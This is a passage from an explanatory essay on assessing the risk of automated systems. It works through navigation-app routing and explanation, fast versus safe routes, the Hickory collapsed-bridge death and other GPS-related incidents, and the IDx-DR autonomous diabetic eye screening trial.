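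The three ratings leave out how often the system fails, so the required level of care doesn't depend on a guess about undiscovered defects. The rule for medical software works the same way. ISO 26262 doesn't cover an ordinary phone app, or a navigation system that works as designed but has an outdated map. A separate rating for the driver is still useful outside the standard, because engineers must then state how much they are relying on people.

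### Where the numbers come from

ISO suggests estimating probabilities from experiments, simulations, earlier designs, experience with products in use and expert judgement. Each has weaknesses, so it suggests combining them where possible. A trial can measure the error rate and the catch rate. Incident reports can reveal failures that nobody anticipated. Monitoring shows how many people use the system, and whether its error rate changes when a hospital buys a new scanner or a city changes its roads. Van Vroonhoven stresses that manufacturers must actively collect this information after a product goes on sale, and revisit their estimates if the risk is greater than they expected.

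Rare harms are difficult to measure even with good records. Suppose a system has done no harm in *n* independent uses. If the true probability of harm is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, which is the 95% upper limit on the probability of harm. After 1,000 uses without harm, the true probability could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000.

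The limit shrinks slowly as routes without a death accumulate. To show that fewer than 1 in 40 million of an app's routes lead to a death, a company would need 120 million routes without one. To support the lower figure of 1 in 2 billion, it would need 6 billion, six times the number in the whole example. Those routes would also have to be independent. If the app sends 10,000 drivers over the same safe bridge, the company learns little about the other bridges on the app's map.

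Measuring the parts of the formula separately is often easier, since errors are more common than deaths. But to support a catch rate of 99%, researchers would have to show drivers 300 dangerous errors and see them catch every one. They could do this only in a simulator, where drivers may be more alert than on a familiar road.

The 3/*n* limit also assumes that someone would have noticed any harm. But a missed diagnosis can go unnoticed, and the patient may never learn that software was involved. If people reported one in ten of the 14 serious harms in the example, the hospital would hear of one or two.

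Incomplete records can also distort the catch rate. The doctors in the example corrected 30 errors and missed 70. If the hospital discovered only 10 of those 70, it would calculate a catch rate of 30 out of 40, or 75%, when the true figure was 30%. Accident reports can make the catch rate look too low, because drivers who notice a bad instruction and ignore it rarely tell anyone.

An average can also hide a group of patients who face a much higher risk. The diagnostic tool makes 100 errors in 100,000 readings. Suppose 10,000 of those readings come from patients with a body type that was rare in the training data, and these readings contain 55 of the errors. The error rate for these patients is 5.5 per 1,000, against 0.5 per 1,000 for everyone else. If the catch rate and the chance of harm are the same for both groups, a tenth of the patients suffer more than half of the serious harms. This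 would be visible only if the manufacturer reported results for each group. If the manufacturer couldn't reduce the errors, it could exclude these patients from the tool's intended use, but they would then lose any benefit from the tool.

### Compared with what?

People also misread scans and take wrong turns without AI, so the 14 serious harms in the example don't alone show whether the hospital should use the tool. If doctors working without it would have caused 20 serious harms in the same 100,000 readings, the tool prevents 6, but if they would have caused 10, it adds 4. A route app might be compared with road signs, or with a paper map that the driver tries to read while driving.

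ISO includes this comparison in its benefit-risk analysis, which manufacturers may use when a risk exceeds their criteria and they can't practicably reduce it further. Manufacturers should consider whether an alternative could give patients the same benefit with less risk. For example, if existing standards don't cover a new use of X-rays, its balance of benefit and risk should be at least as favourable as that of the alternatives. ISO doesn't allow manufacturers to weigh the remaining risk to patients against business or economic advantages.

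The harm from a system should be compared with what would actually happen without it. A tool that is worse than a specialist could still prevent harm in a clinic where patients would otherwise get no examination, but it could increase harm in a hospital that used it to replace a specialist. Even if total harm falls, different people may be harmed. If the tool prevents 10 harms that doctors would have caused and causes 4 that they would have avoided, there are 6 fewer harms overall, but the patients who suffered those 4 would have been safer without it.

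## How a route is calculated and explained

Route planning is a good place to start looking at real systems, because a person can do the basic calculation by hand. A route planner stores the road map as junctions joined by roads, and each road has a travel time. The fastest route is the one whose times add up to the smallest total. Suppose a driver wants to go from junction A to junction D on this map:

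- A to B takes 4 minutes
- B to D, over a bridge, takes 5 minutes
- A to C takes 3 minutes
- C to D takes 8 minutes.

Both routes are easy to list here, but a city has far too many to list. The standard solution is an algorithm that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra devised in 1956. It records the shortest time found so far to each junction. At each step it takes the unfinished junction with the shortest time, checks whether any neighbouring junction can be reached faster through it, and marks it as finished.

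| Step | Junction finished | Best time to B | Best time to C | Best time to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (0 minutes) | 4 | 3 | None yet |
| 2 | C (3 minutes) | 4 | 3 | 11, through C |
| 3 | B (4 minutes) | 4 | 3 | 9, through B |
| 4 | D (9 minutes) | 4 | 3 | 9, through B |

The algorithm finds a route to D at step 2 but continues, because B is still unfinished and might lead to a faster one. It stops when D has the smallest time of the unfinished junctions. Any other route would have to pass through a junction that takes at least as long to reach, and no road takes less than zero minutes, so no route can be faster than A-B-D. Navigation services use quicker methods that prepare shortcuts in advance and can still find the same fastest route.

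### Why this route and not that one

The full reason for the recommendation is that the recommended route takes 4 + 5 = 9 minutes and the route through C takes 3 + 8 = 11. A driver who asks "why not through C?" can get the exact answer that it takes 2 minutes longer. The driver can also learn that the advice would change if the bridge took more than 7 minutes to cross, because the route through C would then be faster.

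An answer of this kind is a contrastive explanation, because it compares what happened with something that did not happen. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) uses the psychologist Denis Hilton's idea that every "why" question contains an unspoken "rather than". To explain why a vehicle took road A, one imagines the vehicle taking another road and identifies what would have been worse, such as a later arrival.

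The explanation of a route depends on which alternative the route is compared with. *RouteExplainer* (2024), which covers problems such as planning a delivery round, lets a person ask about a particular road that the vehicle did not take. The program keeps the route up to that point, sends the vehicle down the rejected road, and calculates the best way to complete the trip from there. This makes the comparison fair. Otherwise, the rejected road might look bad only because a poor route followed it.

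*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) applies the idea to ships that steer themselves while a person supervises. To avoid overloading the supervisor, the explanation includes only the objective on which the chosen path improves most over the alternative, which is the best argument for that path. A supervisor trying to catch a mistake would probably learn more from the objective on which the path does worst.

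Drivers tend to want an explanation when a familiar trip takes a strange route. In *Why is My Route Different Today?*, Schild, Gollapudi and colleagues (2025) give each road two travel times, one for an empty road and one for current traffic. They look for the smallest set of delays that would still make the recommended route the fastest if all other traffic disappeared.

Suppose a jam raises the time on the bridge from 5 minutes to 10, and roadworks raise the time from A to B from 4 minutes to 5. The bridge route now takes 15 minutes, so the app sends the driver through C, which takes 11. The jam alone would be enough to change the route, because the bridge route would still take 14 minutes without the roadworks. With only the roadworks, the bridge route would take 10 minutes and the app would still choose it. The smallest explanation therefore includes only the jam.

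Finding the smallest set is too slow on large maps, so Schild and colleagues solve an easier problem in which they can count only part of a delay. In this example, 2 of the 5 extra minutes on the bridge are enough to make the two routes equal. In a real case from Seattle, their method attributes a long detour on the I-90 highway to heavy traffic on the Route 520 bridge. A simpler method, which collects every delay along the routes the driver might have expected, usually produces a longer list.

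Such an explanation mainly helps when the app is right. Schild and colleagues describe a driver whose app suggests a strange route to avoid a street fair 20 blocks away. The driver can't see the fair, ignores the route and ends up on a complicated drive around it. An explanation could prevent this by giving the driver a reason to follow the correct advice. But the explanation relies on the app's map, so it doesn't protect the driver when the map is wrong.

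### When the bridge is gone

If the bridge collapses and nobody updates the map, the stored time for B to D is still 5 minutes, so the algorithm still returns A-B-D. The explanation that 9 is less than 11 still describes the calculation correctly. But the route now leads to a gap in the road, as at the collapsed bridge in Hickory, North Carolina, where a driver died in 2022.

Correcting the map would fix the advice. Schild and colleagues represent a closed road by giving it a very high travel time, and with that one change the same algorithm would send the driver through C. Without that change, the explanation could do harm, because a driver who doubts the bridge and asks "why not through C?" would get a true answer that gives them a reason to keep going.

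The collapsed bridge is an example of an error in the data. A route can also be wrong because the planner miscalculates or optimizes for the wrong objective. Comparing the times reveals only one of these three problems.

| Error in | Example | Does comparing the times reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | The program stops at step 2 and recommends the route through C | Yes, because 9 is less than 11 |
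| Data | The bridge has collapsed, but the map still gives it 5 minutes | No, because both sums are correct |
| Objective | The bridge route is fastest, but the driver would prefer one with fewer crashes | No, because the sums leave out crashes |

The driver is least needed to catch the calculation error, because mathematicians have proved that the algorithm works and a company can test its program automatically on millions of routes. To catch the data error, the driver needs evidence about the bridge itself, such as when someone last confirmed it was open or when a car last crossed it. To judge the objective, the driver needs to know which factors the planner included and which it left out.

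### What machine learning has added

In the example, every travel time is fixed. Real travel times change through the day, and navigation services now use machine learning to predict them. Google cites the 280 freeway in Northern California, where traffic typically moves at 65 miles per hour between 6 and 7 am but at 15 to 20 in the late afternoon. Google combines such patterns with live traffic data to predict traffic in the near future. Baidu Maps, the Chinese service described in *DuETA* (2022), produces several candidate routes and uses a model to predict the travel time for a given route and departure time.

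*ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes how Google Maps predicted travel times. The service divided roads into segments of 50 to 100 metres and joined about 20 of these into a longer stretch. A neural network then predicted the time for each stretch from recent speeds, past speeds at that time of the week, and other features of the road. It made separate predictions for cars entering the stretch now and at later times up to an hour ahead. If the first stretch was expected to take ten minutes, the service used the prediction for a car entering the second stretch ten minutes from now.

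The total time for a route is the sum of the times for its stretches, and the network predicts the time for each stretch as a whole. It also predicts a time for each segment within a stretch, but Google used the whole-stretch prediction because adding up the segments can also add up their errors. A driver could check that three stretches of 6, 4 and 5 minutes make 15, but could not work out by addition why the network predicted 6 minutes for the first.

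Google's older models predicted each segment separately with a linear regression, which is interpretable in the same way as the equation for heart attack and stroke risk. Compared with the previous system, the neural network reduced the number of badly wrong arrival times by more than 40% in cities such as Sydney. Giving up interpretability for this accuracy seems worthwhile for arrival times, since an error usually loses the driver a few minutes and the driver learns the true travel time by the end of every trip.

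Machine learning can also change what the planner tries to minimise. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a model that learned road preferences from 110 million trips. The model gives each road a penalty and adjusts the penalties until the routes with the lowest total penalty resemble the ones drivers took. Drivers' choices reflect many things, including traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

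The researchers tested how often each method's route exactly matched the one a driver took. The fastest route matched 38.9% of trips worldwide. Adding penalties that engineers had set by hand, for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads, raised this to 42.8%, and the learned costs raised it to 49.6%. The drivers were using navigation at the time, so some of their apparent preferences may reflect the app's earlier advice.

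The service can calculate each road's learned penalty in advance and then use an ordinary shortest-path algorithm to find the route with the lowest total. The app can therefore still give an exact answer to "Why not through C?", but the answer is no longer a number of minutes. It might calculate that the route through C has a total penalty 0.4 higher, which combines time with everything else that led drivers to avoid those roads. The largest version of the model has 360 million adjustable numbers, including a separate one for every road, and there is no explanation attached to each number.

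One of those numbers corrected an error in the map data. A road in Nottingham had a gate that was never closed, but the map wrongly marked the road as private, which sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. Because drivers kept using the gated road, the model learned to favour it. An explanation based on the map alone would have presented the detour as the right route.

It is less clear whether the model would learn to avoid a collapsed bridge. Drivers who know about it stay away, but a quiet road may have few trips even when it is open, so a lack of trips is weak evidence that the road is blocked. The researchers also removed trips that contained loops or were unusually long, to keep out poor data. This is sensible for learning preferences, but it could discard the trip of a driver who reached the bridge and turned back.

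*How we're reimagining Maps with Gemini* (Daniel, 2026) announced in March that Google Maps would describe the trade-offs between routes, such as a longer trip with less traffic or a faster one with a toll. Maps would also warn of disruptions such as roadworks and crashes, using more than 10 million reports a day from drivers. International Business Times' *Google Maps Can Now Plan Your Entire Road Trip* reports a later feature that shows tips about weather, possible delays and tolls before the trip starts, at first only in the United States.

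These are contrastive explanations in everyday language, and a driver can use them without knowing how the neural network works. Reports from other drivers also add evidence about the road itself, which the original comparison of times lacked, but such reports are least likely to exist for a road that hardly anyone uses. Neither announcement mentions crash risk as something the driver can compare.

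### The fastest route may not be the safest

Texas A&M's *Navigation tools could steer drivers to shortest but not safest route* (2022) describes Soheil Sohrabi and Dominique Lord's study of trips between five metropolitan areas in Texas. They combined data on more than 29,000 road segments, including lane width, lighting, traffic, weather and past crashes, to predict crash risk. They found that a route that took 8% less time could carry a 23% higher risk.

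The trade-off was much worse between Austin and Houston, where the longest route took 11% more time and reduced the daily probability of a crash by only 1%. Because a slower route may be only slightly safer, an app would have to calculate the difference in risk for each trip.

*Real-time safest route identification* (Ghoul, Sayed and Fu, 2023) similarly compares the safest and fastest routes within a city. Ten drones filmed traffic in central Athens over several days, according to UBC's *New algorithm maps safest routes for city drivers*, and the researchers used near-misses between vehicles to estimate crash risk. On a network of 102 junctions, the safest routes were on average 22% safer than the fastest and took 11% longer. The safest route was also the fastest for 23% of the pairs of start and end points. The risk estimates could be wrong if some kinds of near-miss rarely turn into crashes.

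A driver can't judge from percentages alone whether the safer route is worth taking. Suppose that the bridge is standing again, and that 10 in every million trips over it end in a crash, compared with 8 in every million through C (these figures are invented). The route through C is 20% safer and takes 2 minutes longer. If everyone took it, there would be one fewer crash for every 500,000 trips, but those trips would add a million minutes, or almost two years, of driving time. That would be a poor exchange if the typical crash dented a bumper, but many people would accept it if the typical crash killed someone.

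Sohrabi and Lord's study doesn't distinguish crashes by severity, so its 23% is an increase in the probability of a crash rather than in expected harm. Slow city streets might have more collisions than a fast rural road but fewer deaths. A driver choosing between the routes would need to see at least:

- the extra time in minutes
- the difference in crashes per million trips, and how many of those crashes cause serious injury or death
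- how certain the estimates are, and whether they reflect current conditions such as flooding or ice.

This is too much for a driver to read at a junction. The app could show it before the trip, or ask the driver once how much time a given reduction in risk is worth and use the answer as a weight for every route. Ghoul and colleagues propose a planner that uses such a weight to balance time and crash risk. In the invented example, the routes are equally good for someone who would spend 1 minute to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of a crash. For anyone who would spend more, the route through C is better. The planner can add up minutes and weighted risk as easily as minutes alone, and its explanation can state the weight.

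Sohrabi objects to leaving the choice to drivers because a crash can also hurt other people on the road. A driver who takes a riskier route to save 2 minutes also puts pedestrians at risk without their consent. That is a good reason for the service to set a minimum level of safety, although it would then also be deciding how much of its users' time that safety is worth.

In 2021, Google announced that Maps would compare the fastest routes and automatically recommend the one least likely to make the driver brake hard, if the arrival time was the same or nearly so. Google estimated that this and related changes could prevent 100 million hard-braking events a year. The announcement doesn't give the maximum difference in minutes. The driver loses almost no time, so the choice needs little explanation, but the rule also excludes a much safer route that takes noticeably longer.

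The rule depends on hard braking being a sign of danger. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) tested this against ten years of crash records from California and Virginia. *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk* (Arora and Li, 2026) reports that segments with more hard braking had higher crash rates, after allowing for factors such as traffic volume and road type. One freeway merge in California had about 70 times the state's average freeway rate of hard braking, and a crash about every six weeks.

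Hard braking is also easier to observe than crashes, and appeared on 18 times as many segments. It could therefore reveal a dangerous road before many people have crashed there. But the study counted crashes of any severity, so it doesn't show that choosing routes with less hard braking avoids the most severe crashes.

This measure also wouldn't reliably detect the missing bridge. If almost nobody drives on the road, few cars will brake or crash there, so a planner could rate it as both fast and safe. Even a planner that balances time and risk correctly needs some way to check whether the road still exists.

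## Fatal accidents after drivers followed navigation directions

Philip Paxson drowned on 30 September 2022 after driving off a collapsed bridge in Hickory that had been impassable for nine years. His widow, Alicia Paxson, later sued Google and the people she holds responsible for the bridge. The case makes it possible to trace how a wrong route on the map reached a driver, although much of the account comes from the family's side.

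### The bridge in Hickory

Paxson, 47, had stayed behind at a friend's house to clean up after his daughter's ninth birthday party. According to Mahoning Matters' *Dad of 2 died after driving off collapsed bridge, family says*, he left in darkness and rain for a drive of about 10 minutes. The family alleges that he didn't know the neighbourhood and that Google Maps directed him across the bridge. His Jeep fell about 20 feet into Snow Creek.

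*A man allegedly drove off a collapsed bridge and because of Google Maps* (Schoenbaum, 2023) reports that state troopers found no barriers or warning signs at the bridge. The North Carolina State Highway Patrol said barricades normally blocked the road but were missing that night after someone vandalised them. No state or local agency maintained the bridge, and the original developer's company had dissolved.

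The family's most specific evidence against Google is a correction that a Hickory resident sent in September 2020 through the app's feature for suggesting edits. WCNC Charlotte reports that she told Google the bridge had washed away several years earlier and that there were no plans to repair it. She wrote again in November, and Google emailed her that month to acknowledge her report and say the change was under review. The family alleges that Google did nothing more, which would mean it had left a correct report unresolved for two years when Paxson set out.

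WCNC Charlotte also compared screenshots from MapQuest and Google Maps. MapQuest showed a break in the road, and Google Maps did not. This suggests that a map company could get the information, but WCNC made the comparison a year after the accident, so it doesn't prove that MapQuest showed the break in 2022.

The other defendants are Google's parent company Alphabet, two North Carolina companies (Tarde and Hinckley Gauvain) and a man named James Tarlton. The family alleges that the last three were responsible for the bridge or the land around it and failed to repair the bridge, block it or put up warnings. Saltz Mongeluzzi Bendesky, the family's law firm, claims in *Lawsuit filed against Google, Private Road Owners, After Motorist Misguided* (2023) that other drivers had narrowly escaped the same fall.

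Google expressed sympathy for the family and said that its goal was to provide accurate routes and that it was reviewing the lawsuit. *Google Responds To Lawsuit Filed By Hickory Widow* (Gilbert, 2023) reported the same position eight days after the family filed the case on 19 September 2023. None of this coverage reports a ruling, so the negligence claims are allegations rather than findings.

Paxson's family says that Google Maps still showed the bridge as passable in April 2023, after his death, and Hiru News reports that the app kept directing drivers over it until the Thursday after the lawsuit began. By then neighbours had put concrete barriers on the side Paxson had approached from.

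Checking users' corrections is a slow form of oversight, but it can still prevent deaths at a missing bridge, because the error endangers every new driver until someone fixes the map. Correcting the map at any time in those two years would have protected Paxson.

### What a driver could notice in time

Paxson had the authority to reject the route, since he could stop or turn around without asking anyone. A useful human check also requires the ability to detect an error and the time to act on it, and he was in a much weaker position on both.

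A missing bridge is hard to see at night because a gap reflects almost no light from the headlights, and rain makes the road even harder to see. According to the family's complaint, the accident happened at about 11 p.m. on an unlit road. Someone who drove there every day would have known that the bridge was gone, but a stranger had only the map and the short stretch of road visible ahead.

Even a driver who sees the gap may not be able to stop in time. Suppose a car is travelling at 35 miles an hour on a wet road, the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, and braking slows the car by 5 metres per second every second. The car travels about 23 metres before the driver brakes and another 25 metres while braking. If the headlights reveal the gap from 40 metres away, the car reaches the edge at about 20 miles an hour. At an initial speed of 25 miles an hour, the same driver would stop after 29 metres,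 before reaching the gap. These figures are assumptions, and Paxson's own speed may have been lower, since his lawyers say he was driving cautiously.

Trust in the app also affects how closely drivers look at the road, and someone used to correct directions may assume an odd-looking back road is a shortcut. But it would be unfair to blame this death on automation bias, because without barriers, signs or street lights, Paxson may have had no evidence that the route was unsafe until he was almost at the edge.

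The catch rate at the bridge could have been high on average but close to zero for a stranger on a rainy night with the barricades gone. If, for example, the app had sent 500 drivers towards the gap over nine years, and 499 had turned back because they knew the bridge, saw the barricades or arrived in daylight, the catch rate would have been 99.8% despite one death. A navigation company that relied on the average would overestimate how likely a driver was to notice the error when the danger was greatest.

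### Three deaths at an unfinished bridge

In a similar accident on 24 November 2024, a car carrying three men fell from a partly built bridge into the Ramganga River in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. Udayavani's *PWD, Google Maps officials booked in Bareilly bridge death case* (2024) reports that police said the men had been following Google Maps. *Three cousins die after Google Maps 'told them to drive off unfinished bridge'* (Heren, 2024) describes the night as foggy.

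Deccan Chronicle's *3 Killed in UP Bridge Accident, Google Maps Blamed* reports that the bridge lacked adequate barricades or warning signs, and that local people said several accidents had already happened there. Police opened a case against four Public Works Department engineers and an unnamed Google Maps official, which doesn't establish that any of them was at fault.

In both accidents, the drivers had neither an accurate map nor a barrier to protect them. It would be a mistake to multiply the probabilities of these two failures, as in ISO's example of the insulated wire, because they may share a cause. When nobody looks after a road, there may be nobody to replace the barriers and nobody responsible for telling the map companies that it has closed. Suppose barriers are missing at one closed bridge in ten and the map is wrong about one in ten. Both failures would occur together at one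 closed bridge in a hundred if they were independent, but at one in ten if the same neglect always caused both.

### What 158 news reports can show

Two accidents are too few to show what usually goes wrong. *Understanding "Death by GPS"* (Lin, Kuehl and colleagues, 2017) provides the broadest evidence, a collection of reports of serious navigation incidents. The researchers contacted police departments in the United States and Germany and two American safety agencies, and found that no authoritative database existed. They therefore gathered incidents from news stories, a method that public health researchers use to study rare events such as collisions between wheelchairs and cars.

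They searched a news database for English-language stories from 2010 onwards and found 408 relevant articles. Removing opinion columns and duplicate accounts left 158 separate incidents. Two researchers trained in geography and computer science classified each incident by seriousness, type, cause and other features. To check that they agreed, they first classified the same 40 articles separately, and agreement was substantial on every feature.

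The incidents killed 52 people, including two children. The results table lists 44 fatal incidents, although the text once gives 45. Another 23 incidents caused serious injuries, and more than half caused no deaths or serious injuries. Crashes were the most common type, with 90 cases, and 31 incidents left people stranded or stuck. Another 25 were long detours. In one, a group of skiers heading for the Alpine resort of La Plagne arrived in a town called Plagne, 715 km away. In the rest, people drove on the wrong side of the road or entered places where they weren't allowed.

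In an American sample of police reports, 15% of crashes involved a single vehicle, compared with 57% in the news collection. Many of the single vehicles in the news collection hit low bridges, or walls or guardrails on narrow roads.

The news stories gave enough detail to identify a technological cause in 120 incidents. In 64 of these, the road was on the map but information about it was missing or wrong, most often its surface, its width or the height of a bridge above it. Only 5 involved an object that was missing from the map or shown incorrectly. Temporary blockages accounted for 3 incidents and bridge limitations for 2, so accidents like Paxson's seem to be a small part of the problem. There is no category for routes that the algorithm miscalculated. Comparing travel times would have helped few of these drivers, because most of the errors were in the data.

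Another 18 incidents involved a route preference that was wrong or unclear to the driver. A Canadian couple in Nevada chose the "shortest" route, which included a barely maintained road. They were stranded for 49 days, and the husband died. A further 18 involved unclear instructions or displays. At night, one driver who was told to turn right turned onto a railway line beside a motorway entrance. A train destroyed the car 10 km later, after the driver had jumped out.

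The app can also cause harm when its route is correct. Distraction played a part in 21 of the fatal incidents, nearly half. In five of those, the driver was using a feature that wasn't needed for navigation, and one driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map. This is a reason to be careful with on-screen explanations, since reading one takes the driver's eyes off the road.

### Why the count does not give a rate

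Dividing the 52 deaths by the number of trips people make with navigation does not give a reliable probability of death. The first reason is that nobody knows what share of incidents reached the news. The true number of deaths would be 104 if newspapers reported half of them, and 1,040 if they reported one in twenty.

The sample is also uneven. Newspapers may favor reporting fatal accidents over minor ones, which would make navigation incidents look deadlier than they are. But if a driver dies alone, there may be nobody to say that an app was involved. Lin and colleagues point out that these two biases could partly cancel out. They also note that 97% of the articles came from five English-speaking countries, and that navigation probably saves lives, for example by guiding people to emergency help.

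The same missing denominator affects Lin and colleagues' finding about unfamiliar roads. Of the incidents where they could tell whether the driver was local, 78% involved visitors, and they conclude that visitors face a much greater risk. But visitors also use navigation more. Their risk per trip would be about 3.5 times that of locals if they made half of all navigated trips, and equal to it if they made 78%. Drivers plausibly catch a smaller share of navigation errors on unfamiliar roads, but these figures are not enough to estimate how much smaller.

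News reports also cannot show how often drivers catch navigation errors, because they leave out drivers who turned round in time. The reports are most useful for finding kinds of failure that a company should test for, and for establishing that at least 52 people died.

### When a few minutes matter

The severity of a routing error depends on who is using the route. WSOC-TV's *'Man could have died'* gives an example from Wingate, North Carolina. Olin Austin, who farms nearby, said that GPS directions sent an ambulance up a private gravel road, and that it kept reaching a dead end until neighbours persuaded the crew to follow them. A reporter confirmed that Google Maps directed drivers onto the road, but the report doesn't establish which navigation system the ambulance crew used.

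A delivery driver who makes the same mistake turns round and loses a few minutes, which would count as negligible on ISO's example five-level severity scale. The ambulance crew can discover the mistake just as quickly, but the patient has already lost the time, so turning round counts as catching the mistake only for the delivery.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a wrong turn adds five minutes to a trip, and that one ambulance patient in 100 is so ill that this delay is fatal. A thousand wrong turns would delay delivery drivers by about 83 hours in total. If the same calculation led ambulances to make the same error a thousand times, ten patients would die.

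People fleeing a wildfire are in a similar position. A dead end could leave a family no time to turn back, and if an app sends a whole neighbourhood down the same road, one wrongly recorded closure or unmapped gate affects everyone at once. An ordinary route request contains a start, a destination and perhaps a type of vehicle, but not the reason for the trip. A company that rates navigation as low in severity is therefore rating the harm to its typical user. The law partly makes this distinction by treating emergency dispatch separately from ordinary navigation.

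### Keeping drivers away from a missing bridge

The remedies for a wrong map act at different points between the error and the harm.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier | Stops the car or makes the danger visible earlier | Someone maintaining it |
| Faster map correction | Removes the error for every later user of that map | A report and a company that acts on it |
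| Warning | Gives the driver a reason to slow down or choose another road | The driver reading it in time |
| Withholding the route | Keeps drivers away while the data are doubtful | A way to identify doubtful roads |

A barrier protects everyone on the road, whichever app they use. Even a barrier too weak to stop a car could help if it had reflectors. In the braking example, the driver needed 48 metres to stop and had 40, so a reflector visible from 100 metres would have left more than enough room. But barriers can disappear, as the barricades in Hickory did, and a navigation company has no control over that.

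Correcting the map reduces errors before directions reach the driver, so it doesn't rely on the driver. One correction protects every later user, which makes it an unusually good use of a reviewer's time, but it has to happen quickly. If 50 drivers a year follow the wrong route, a two-day review exposes fewer than one driver on average, while a two-year review exposes 100.

Warnings are a weaker safeguard. Lin and colleagues criticise devices that tell drivers to pay attention to their surroundings every time the device starts, because such general warnings are known to be ineffective. If one route in 10 million is dangerous, the message is irrelevant on the other 9,999,999, and people learn to dismiss it. Lin and colleagues propose specific warnings instead, such as when a driver chooses a "shortest" route through an unsafe area.

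They also suggest that a map company could leave a road out of its network until it has reliable information about the road's surface and the clearance under bridges. The route planner could keep ordinary cars off dirt roads after 20 centimetres of rain in a day, but it would then also avoid many safe roads.

The extra driving time may be small compared with the risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a doubtful road leads to a missing bridge. If drivers notice the gap 99% of the time and half of those who don't notice it die, the risk of death is 1 in 20,000 per trip. If avoiding the road adds 3 minutes to each trip, withholding it adds about 60,000 minutes, or six weeks, of driving for each life saved. For an ordinary road with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a missing bridge, withholding it would add about 114 years of driving for each life saved. Withholding therefore makes sense for doubtful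 roads, but not for every road that could conceivably be closed.

This also changes how much evidence a company should need before it withholds a road. The family argues that Google could have used its traffic data to see that nobody had crossed the bridge since 2013. A lack of trips is weak evidence that a road is closed, but it can be enough to justify leaving the road out of directions, because few people will have to take the detour. The app could still offer the road to people who live on it.

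A report from a resident is stronger evidence. If only half of such reports were true, the risk in the example would rise to 1 in 400 per trip, and routing drivers around the road would add 20 hours of driving time per life saved. It would then be reasonable to close the road on the map as soon as the report arrived and review the report afterwards. In Hickory, according to the family, the company instead left the route over the bridge available while the correction waited for approval.

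The company has good reason to review reports of closures, because people might file false ones to keep traffic off their street. A false report about a main road could delay thousands of drivers. The company could therefore ask for more evidence before marking a busy road as closed, where other drivers would soon confirm or contradict the report, than before marking a quiet one.

### What an explanation or approval could replace

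An explanation could warn drivers if it included evidence about the road. With a message such as "a resident reported this bridge missing in 2020", Paxson would have known what to look for before he left the party. But a company that has this information can withhold the route, which also protects drivers who never read the message. An explanation also cannot replace a correction when the company has no sign that anything is wrong.

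Explanations are more useful when the driver has a real choice to make. The couple in Nevada needed to know that the shortest route used a poorly maintained road. Whether to take such a road also depends on the vehicle, the supplies on board and how much the travellers mind a longer drive. The travellers have better information about these than the app has.

Asking Paxson to approve the route would have added little in Hickory, because he would have relied on the same wrong map. A company employee checking each route would usually rely on it too, and would have to check an enormous number of routes to find one missing bridge. The employee could do far more good by investigating a single report, for example by looking at a recent aerial photograph or phoning someone nearby.

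Approval by a person makes more sense for ambulances. In the example, avoiding the doubtful road adds 3 minutes to the trip. If one patient in 1,000 would die from that delay, the detour is more dangerous than the road, even if a fall would kill all four people on board. A rule that is right for commuters would therefore be wrong for this trip. A dispatcher who knows the district or can call a neighbour may be able to find out whether the road is open before the ambulance reaches it.

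## Eye and breast screening without a doctor reading every image

A family doctor's clinic usually has nobody who can check a photograph of a retina for early disease. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines such photographs for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist reading them. It was the first diagnostic AI in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to work this way.

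### The trial behind IDx-DR

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. More than 24,000 Americans lose some or all of their vision to it each year, and treatment works best early. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics to test a program that detects retinopathy without a doctor reading the images. None had previously been diagnosed with retinopathy, and the trial excluded anyone with lasting vision loss, blurred vision or floaters.

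Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. One of the program's algorithms checked the pictures and prompted staff to retake any that were too poor. Another tested for "more than mild" disease, the stage at which a yearly check is no longer enough. For comparison, certified photographers took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes, and three expert readers in Wisconsin graded them without knowing the program's result. The program and the experts both produced a usable result for 819 people.

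| | More than mild disease | No or mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| Program refers the patient | 173 | 65 |
| Program clears the patient | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%. The company that makes IDx-DR paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the company away from the results.

Another 40 people lacked a complete expert grading. If the program had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. The program couldn't give a result for 33 others because their images were too poor, and 10 of those people had the disease. A clinic would still need to send such patients to a specialist.

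The program was better at finding the cases that most needed treatment. It flagged all 16 people with the most advanced form of retinopathy and 37 of the 38 whose photographs showed that their sight was at risk. When the experts also used a retinal scan that measures swelling, they found 51 people whose sight was at risk, and the program had flagged 47 of them.

### Why eye screening suited autonomy

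A positive result sends the patient to an eye care provider, who examines the eye before treating anything. Each of the 65 false alarms would therefore have led to an unnecessary appointment, but not an unnecessary operation. Nobody checks a negative result, so the safeguard for the 25 missed patients is another test a year later, which helps because retinopathy usually takes years to threaten someone's sight.

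If each year's test were independent, the program would miss the same patient twice in a row 1.6% of the time (0.128 × 0.128). The true figure is probably higher because the program's pictures cover less than half of the area the experts saw, and damage outside that area would be out of view again the next year. But disease gets easier to find as it gets worse.

The alternative to AI screening was often no examination. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as doctors recommend, which *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* attributes to cost, logistics and a lack of local specialists. Even when patients are examined, cases can be missed. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists looking directly into the eye found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, by the same grading standard.

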